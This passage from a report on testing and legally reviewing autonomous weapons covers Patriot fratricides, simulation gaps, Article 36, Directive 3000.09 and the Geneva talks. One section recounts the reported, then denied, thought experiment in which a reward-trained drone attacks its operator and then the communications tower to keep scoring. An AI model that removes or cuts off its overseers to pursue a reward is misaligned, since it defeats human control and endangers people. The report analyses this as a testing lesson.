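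The volunteers revealed faults that neither method had predicted. Some pulled on the leg so gently that the robot didn't register it, and sometimes the tracking system lost the leg and reported it in the wrong place. The team changed the simulator to match, partly by letting the simulated person pull with as little as 1 newton of force instead of 5. In the next 500 simulated runs, the control software crashed once because its motion planner didn't respond in time, which had never happened in the 100 trials with people.

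Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model changed almost nothing at first. The model let the robot read its sensors again and again until it got the right answer, whereas the team had measured how often a sensor spoiled a whole handover. Once they allowed one reading per handover and added the dropped legs and the crash, the result followed from a simple product of the chances that pressure sensing, location sensing, grip and motion planning all work:

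0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team adjusted both models to fit the trials, so the three figures aren't independent. Also, 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 80 to 93 per cent. Predicting the results of new trials would be a stronger test. The earlier disagreements were more valuable, since each one exposed an omission.

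One of them remained, involving a requirement that the robot hand over the leg if the person is ready. The robot met it all 446 times in simulation, but failed in 10 of 98 cases with real people. The simulator's monitor had defined "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so it could never detect a sensor error. The invented drone likewise got a perfect score because it was scored against its own beliefs.

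Neither the trials nor the simulation tested whether the robot keeps hold of the leg when the person isn't ready, because the volunteers and the simulated person were always ready. The simulation still recorded 53 passes on this requirement. That number equals the 32 pulls that the simulated sensors missed plus 21 tracking errors, so the monitor apparently counted sensor errors as cases where the person wasn't ready.

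### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just Iraq's. Patriot sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, which their rules allowed, but they were acting on a wrong classification, as the drone did at the warm wall.

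Several ordinary faults had combined. The Tornado's transponder wasn't working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. They also had little time, about a minute according to the ministry and less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

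Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby was enough to make it fire. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F-18.

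Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the shootdowns, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying what it tracked. The Army assumed that the crews would compensate, but no test checked whether they could overrule the software's errors in the seconds they had. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was also wrong for the mix of traffic it met. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that this way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If each of about 60 Patriot units could have tracked every flight, there were about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and a one-in-a-million error would probably happen two or three times. The automatic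 mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft don't fly.

A test of the invented drone could repeat the Army's mistake. If an operator supervised twelve drones and had ten seconds to cancel any mark, the test would have to include that operator late in a long shift in which every earlier mark was correct. An attentive volunteer who knows an error is coming would make the safeguard look far better than it is.

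### What an enemy adds

Iraqi deception did not cause the Patriot shootdowns, but an enemy can deliberately make field conditions differ more from test conditions. It can also make the situations a weapon handles worst more common. Wood therefore thinks that testing a military system is never really complete.

Decoys are the simplest case. A drone that strikes an inflatable tank with a heater inside wastes a munition if the decoy stands in open desert, but could kill patients if it stands next to a clinic. If the simulator contains only real tanks, the drone's score for recognising them doesn't show whether it would mistake a decoy for one.

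If soldiers disguise themselves by traveling in the same kind of van as local families, a drone that spares vans will spare the soldiers too, and one that marks vans as targets will kill families. Better image recognition doesn't help when the vehicles look identical from above, so testers have to report both kinds of error, not only the share of targets found.

Jamming can cut the drone off from its operator, and false satellite signals can cause a worse failure by misdirecting a strike. Suppose such signals shift the drone's estimate of its own position by 80 metres. The drone detects a tank with nobody nearby and applies its 100-metre rule correctly, so its log would show no fault in the decision, but it sends the munition the coordinates of a house.

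Real engagements would be the best check on a simulator, but they are scarce. US Patriot units had 11 engagements in the main 2003 campaign, and two were against friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be between about 2 and 52 per cent. The circumstances of those 11 engagements also may not recur in another war.

Some of the most important events are rare. Suppose one vehicle in 5,000 has a crew climbing out with their hands up. A random set of 3,000 scenes has a 55 per cent chance of containing no such crew. Even in a much larger set, a drone that marks every surrendering crew as a target could still score 99.98 per cent if it judges every other scene correctly. Testers therefore need separate scenes of surrender, with a separate pass mark. The behaviour in those scenes must also be realistic, but designers may have little evidence of how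 frightened people surrender to a drone overhead. A crew might wave a shirt, crawl under the vehicle or leave the engine running.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

In June 2023, newspapers reported that a US Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a simulation. The story came from a conference talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations. According to the conference summary, which Willison (2023) quoted, the drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but its operator gave the final permission. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. In Hamilton's account, its trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

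The Air Force denied within about a day that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton said he had described a thought experiment, but that its outcome was still plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the thought experiment came from outside the military.

A real result of this kind would have shown that the designers had chosen a bad reward, one that rewarded destroying missile sites but did not penalize killing the operator. It would not have shown that every autonomous weapon would do the same, or how often a finished weapon would.

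The result would also have depended on the simulator's design. The drone can learn to attack the operator only if the simulator includes the operator as a possible target and lets the drone keep earning points after the attack. A simulator without an operator could never produce this failure, so a clean record there would be no evidence of safety. The detail about the tower illustrates that forbidding one bad solution doesn't remove the reward for finding another, so a repair has to be tested against more than the failure that prompted it.

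Wood argues that tests exist to find such behaviour, and that a public outcry over every failure encourages developers to hide their failures. He says a drone that attacked its operator would not pass the Pentagon's review. His argument is sound as long as someone acts on the results. Tests had found Patriot's problem years earlier, but the system still had it when crews went to war.

### Changes after approval

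Test results describe one version of a system, in the conditions of the test. Suppose the drone's maker retrains its recognition network on new pictures of tanks. The new network finds more tanks but gives slightly lower scores to people, so somebody who used to score 0.65 now scores 0.58. The decision code and the threshold of 0.6 are unchanged, so the proof that the drone never marks a vehicle while its software registers a civilian nearby is still valid. But the software now registers civilians less often, and the detection rates that testers measured no longer apply.

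Learning in the field makes this harder to manage. If every drone adjusts its own network after each mission, a fleet of 50 soon becomes 50 different, untested systems. The maker can instead freeze the network, collect recordings from the fleet and issue a retrained version after new tests. The drones then adapt more slowly, so an enemy's new camouflage will keep working until the next release.

Test results can also become outdated when the software stays the same but the people using it change. Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and trained them less. A test with the earlier crews would have been a poor guide to Patriot's performance in 2003.

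Retesting after an update is a partial answer, whatever the law requires. Testers can rerun the old scenes and look for any that the drone used to pass and now fails. This reveals abilities that the update damaged, but not failures in situations the scenes never covered. It also proves little if the developers trained the new version on the same scenes.

Monitoring during use can help when conditions differ from those tested. The drone could measure the contrast of its heat images and turn back when it falls below the lowest level in the tests, which would have protected the person at the warm wall. This check would not protect the man under the tarpaulin, because that image looks normal. To learn about people the drone failed to detect, its users need outside evidence, such as inspections of the places it struck, which comes too late for the first victims.

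The Patriot case shows that either measure achieves little if the organisation doesn't respond. When the Army tested upgraded software a few years after the shootdowns, conditions like those of 2003, including lost tracks and broken network links, were still common, according to Hawley. The test crews were also so poorly trained that the investigators doubted whether the test could measure what the upgrade had improved. The request to release the software still mostly did not address the human performance problems the test had exposed.

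## How test results are used to approve or reject a weapon

The Army sent Patriot to war in 2003 despite what its own tests had found. Legal and policy rules are supposed to make that harder by specifying who must review the evidence and what questions they must ask, and by requiring a new review when the weapon changes.

### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some members have none, according to a transcript of the United Nations'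 *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The article doesn't prescribe a review method, set a minimum amount of evidence or provide for an outside inspector, and states rarely publish their reviews. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) notes that the United States discloses how it reviews weapons but not its conclusions about any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a reviewer approved more than the tests supported.

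A lawyer reviewing a rifle can ask whether the bullet causes needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it. Whether the rifle kills civilians depends mostly on the soldier. In the invented drone, the software makes part of the soldier's decision, so the lawyer has to predict which vehicles the software will mark. The code doesn't show that the drone fails to detect 30 of every 100 civilians in a town, so the lawyer has to get that figure from the testers and ask which town they tested in.

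The reviewer also has to know which objects make up the weapon. The definition that states agreed in September 2026 covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could include sensors and analysis software that are merely capable of contributing to an attack, and that Article 36 might then require a review of equipment that isn't a weapon in itself.

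The hypothetical drone carries no munition. If the two are reviewed separately, the munition passes because it lands where it should, and the drone passes because it carries only a camera and a radio. Only a test of both together would show the munition landing beside a person the drone had failed to detect. In a network where any of 20 sensors can direct any of 10 launchers, there are 200 possible pairs, and Sari points out that nobody may know in advance which ones will form.

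### Approval with conditions

Because the article covers "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve the drone for open desert and reject it for towns. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, lists limits a state could set on the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.

A cap on how many vehicles the drone may assess per flight is easy to combine with test results. If the cap is 20, then at the error rates given earlier, the drone would make one wrongful mark in about 500 flights over the desert, but 1.5 per flight over the town. Using it over the town would still be unacceptable, but the cap would limit the damage if somebody sent it there by mistake.

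The person launching the drone must also be able to check that a condition is met. A condition such as "only where fewer than one vehicle in 100 has a civilian nearby" matches the evidence closely, but nobody at a launch site can count that. It is easier to check "only inside this boundary, in daylight, for two hours". But if refugees have camped inside the boundary since the last survey, the operator can obey that condition and still fly the drone in a situation the tests didn't cover.

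Regan and Davidovic recommend gradual deployment, in which a state certifies a few functions first and slowly allows riskier unsupervised tasks, much as hospitals do with junior doctors. The drone might begin by only reporting vehicles, then mark them with an operator's approval, and much later mark them alone. The early stages would produce real recordings, which Regan and Davidovic prefer to simulated data when the risks are especially high. However, the record needs to include any marks the operator cancels. If the operator cancelled six bad marks in the second stage, a log of completed strikes would omit them, and the drone would repeat those mistakes in the third stage.

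### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An update can invalidate test results, so the legal question is how large a change must be before a state has to review the weapon again. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", arguing that the word invites permissive readings. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal reviews. According to a second United Nations transcript, the chair adopted "material" throughout the revised draft of 3 September 2026, saying that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

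"Material" may not be much clearer. An engineer might call retraining the drone's network a routine update, but it decided the outcome for the person whose score fell just below the threshold. Nobody can tell whether a change is material without running tests, so a state can't test only the changes it already knows are material. A workable rule would require a standard set of tests after every change, and a full legal review if the error rates move by more than a preset amount.

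A change of location can matter as much as a change of software. Regan and Davidovic argue that a state should repeat some of the testing whenever it sends a weapon into a new environment, and should decide when accumulated changes amount to a new weapon.

A weapon that learns during a mission would change faster than anyone could review it. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly can't undergo the testing needed to make fielding them permissible. Under the December draft, which is narrower, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly alter its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. Read literally, that would stop the drone from extending its own search area but might not stop it from adjusting how it recognises people.

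### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which programmes must demonstrate partly through testing. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. After a change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

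Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A previously approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. For an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one.

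These rules require several things that the tests described earlier in this report lacked, especially an active enemy. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials have to decide how many error-free runs are enough. They can adjust that number for different weapons, but they could also choose it to meet a deadline.

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, but they still need testing and legal review. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. This is the kind of weapon whose failures are best documented, and a Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify for the exemption.

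Lundgren and Wood were still using the directive's 2023 edition for the Pentagon's definition in November 2026. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means. Tan favours updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. The wording determines which weapons go to the senior officials. If an operator approves each of the drone's marks with a click, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and skips the senior review, even if the operator approves 200 marks an hour without looking closely. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

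### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give itself and the defense secretary an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and writes its own assessment of the results.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save over $300 million a year.

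The cut left the directive's testing requirements in place, and the services can still run good tests. But it left fewer people outside the programme to question choices such as placing every simulated civilian in daylight. Autonomous weapons probably need more of that scrutiny than older ones, because the failures a test finds depend so heavily on which scenes the testers choose. The damage will be hard to measure, because a test plan doesn't show whether anyone challenged it. An independent office is also meant to duplicate some of the services' work, as the Army's handling of the Patriot results suggests.

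### JSP 936

The British equivalent, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is broader. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it applies to all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Projects must assess ethical risks, collect evidence from verification and validation, and keep monitoring a system in use, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Legal reviews, which the UK must carry out as a party to Additional Protocol I, are a separate process.

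JSP 936 therefore depends less on what counts as an autonomous weapon. This helps in Britain, where the ministry's 2017 doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood argue that this strict definition served a political aim by letting the government announce that it had no such weapons. The invented drone cannot understand intent in this way, so the doctrine would not have classed it as autonomous, but JSP 936 would apply to the drone because its recognition network is AI.

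The American directive is more specific than JSP 936 about the enemy and names the officials who must approve a weapon. JSP 936 covers some systems that the directive does not, such as software that only recommends targets. Neither document sets a general limit on how often a weapon may be wrong.

### The Geneva talks

An agreed international standard could at least make states ask similar questions about their tests. In the September 2026 session, delegates disagreed about whether the text should specify "realistic" simulations. The December draft had done so, but by September the text referred only to simulations. Australia and Mexico wanted "realistic" restored, and Ukraine's delegate argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico and Singapore were also open to wording from the ICRC, which Mexico understood as a call for representative tests. The UK proposed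 simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough. Stop Killer Robots had already urged caution about relying on realistic simulations.

"Representative" may be a more useful word than "realistic". A simulator can render every brick of a street realistically and still leave out awnings, but a representative set of scenes would include awnings about as often as the drone encounters them.

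Earlier wording had asked states to ensure that people understand what a weapon can do. In another change that could matter more, the chair asked states only to ensure that it can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. A test report might satisfy the new wording even if the commander who launches the weapon has never seen it.

States adopted the group's final report, which isn't binding, by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews. A later version used "must", but Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that this only reflected each state's existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

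On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the weapons convention agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over two years (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), and the instrument's legal status remains open. Every decision needs consensus, so one state can block a testing requirement it opposes.

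During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops on written combat scenarios, each with questions about the law, according to UNODA (2026). Reviewers in different countries could turn the same scenarios into tests and compare their answers without waiting for a treaty, but they would still have to agree on which answers were right.

### Whether robots could do better than soldiers

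Suppose a state followed all these rules and the drone had an excellent record. People disagree about what that would justify.

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, holds that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is certain what it has identified. Arkin also cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In September 2026, Russia's delegate saw "big advantages" in these weapons for humanitarian law and no need for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

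The Patriot case partly supports the point about self-protection. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, and nobody would have died if an uncrewed battery had waited and been hit. But the false alarm came from the Patriot system itself. The survey is weaker evidence for Arkin's conclusion because it measures attitudes, not how often soldiers attack the wrong people, and has no data on robots.

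A direct test would show soldiers and the drone the same images of the same scenes. Suppose the soldiers wrongly mark 4 vehicles in 100 and the drone, with the stricter rule described earlier, wrongly marks 2.5. That would be evidence for Arkin's view, but it wouldn't settle whether using the drone would save lives. If the drone is cheap enough that commanders send it after 300 vehicles when they would have sent soldiers after only 100, wrongful marks rise from 4 to 7.5. Drones with the same software would also all make the same mistake, such as missing a person under an awning, while soldiers' mistakes vary.

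A soldier working alone may also be the wrong comparison. Regan and Davidovic want testers to compare an AI weapon with the available alternatives, including a soldier whose software warns of civilians but can't mark anything. If a soldier with this software wrongly marked only 1 vehicle in 100, the fact that the drone outperformed unaided soldiers would be a poor reason to let it act alone.

### Testing as a duty

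Regan and Davidovic think states may develop AI weapons to protect their populations but must test them. They base this duty on *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war, which extends just war theory. The traditional theory covers when and how a state may fight. They argue that a state also does wrong if it prepares for war in a way that makes unjust wars or unjust killings more likely. In their view, deploying a poorly tested weapon does this, so it is wrong even before the weapon hurts anyone.

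On this view, a state that fields an untested drone has acted wrongly even if the drone happens to make no mistakes. A good record is necessary but doesn't by itself make each use right. Commanders also need grounds to trust that the weapon will act in line with ethical principles, as well as predictably. (A drone that reliably marks every vehicle it sees is perfectly predictable.)

They add that states have a duty, which no test can fulfil, to avoid pushing rivals into deploying untested weapons. If a state boasts of a decisive advantage from AI weapons, its rivals may feel threatened and rush out their own without proper tests. States should therefore avoid talk of an arms race, publish how they test, and perhaps let outsiders observe a weapon in operation. This is sensible, but a state that reveals where its drone fails also shows an enemy where to put its tanks, so public evidence will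 probably be thinnest about the most important weaknesses.

### Objections that better tests could answer

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long argued that machines lack the common sense and awareness of context needed to tell fighters from civilians. Much of this is a prediction about performance. If a drone could reliably distinguish a farmer with a rifle from a fighter in scenes its developers had never seen, that prediction would be wrong, at least for those scenes. Arkin replies that the standard should be human performance, which is far from perfect. The evidence currently favours Sharkey for the difficult cases, because researchers haven't produced agreed answers for scoring them.

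Whether a weapon counts as unpredictable also depends partly on the evidence about it. The ICRC has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The December draft would similarly prohibit use if nobody can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires. Tests can show that a particular weapon falls outside these proposed bans when used in a stated place and period. They give weaker evidence of how the weapon will perform against an enemy who studies it, so it is much easier to make the case for a weapon that defends a ship at sea than for a drone over a contested town.

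### Objections that test scores leave standing

Another version of the argument about judgement holds that the law requires a person to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and that a machine hasn't weighed anything even if it produces the same answer. A perfect test score wouldn't answer this objection. One reply is that the commander does the weighing before launch. As Lee points out in *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, neither just war ethics nor the law of war demands continuous human control of a weapon. This reply works for a strike on one tank in the next ten minutes, but it is less convincing for a drone that searches a district all day, because the commander can't weigh lives against a target that hasn't been found yet.

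The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would be a war crime. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, its commander could not control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

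The December draft gives the usual reply, that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. Testing strengthens this reply in some cases. A commander who knew that the drone fails to recognize 30 civilians in 100 and sent it over a town anyway is plainly to blame. Testing helps less when the drone kills a family while staying within an error rate that officials lawfully accepted, because each person involved can point to a sound decision. Defenders of the weapons answer that the same is true when a well-made shell misses. Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons whose choices nobody could foresee, so evidence that makes a weapon predictable narrows the gap in responsibility, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the remaining harm.

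The objection from dignity applies to lawful killings as well as mistakes. Its supporters hold that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a pattern, without anyone recognising that a human life was at stake. More accurate sensors would not answer this objection. Lee replies that war has always violated dignity, through acts such as enslavement, rape and torture, and doubts that autonomous weapons are a special case. The comparison is awkward because the law forbids all three acts outright. Lee also quotes the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who makes the more limited point that if many weapons offend against human dignity, objections to autonomous weapons should not rely too heavily on it. An artillery shell, for example, doesn't recognise anybody either, although a person usually chose where to aim it.

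The ICRC (2026) proposes a rule that states could adopt without first agreeing on dignity. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under this rule, a state could use test results to argue that the invented drone recognises tanks well enough, but not to get approval for it to target the crew after they climb out, however well it scored at telling soldiers from civilians.
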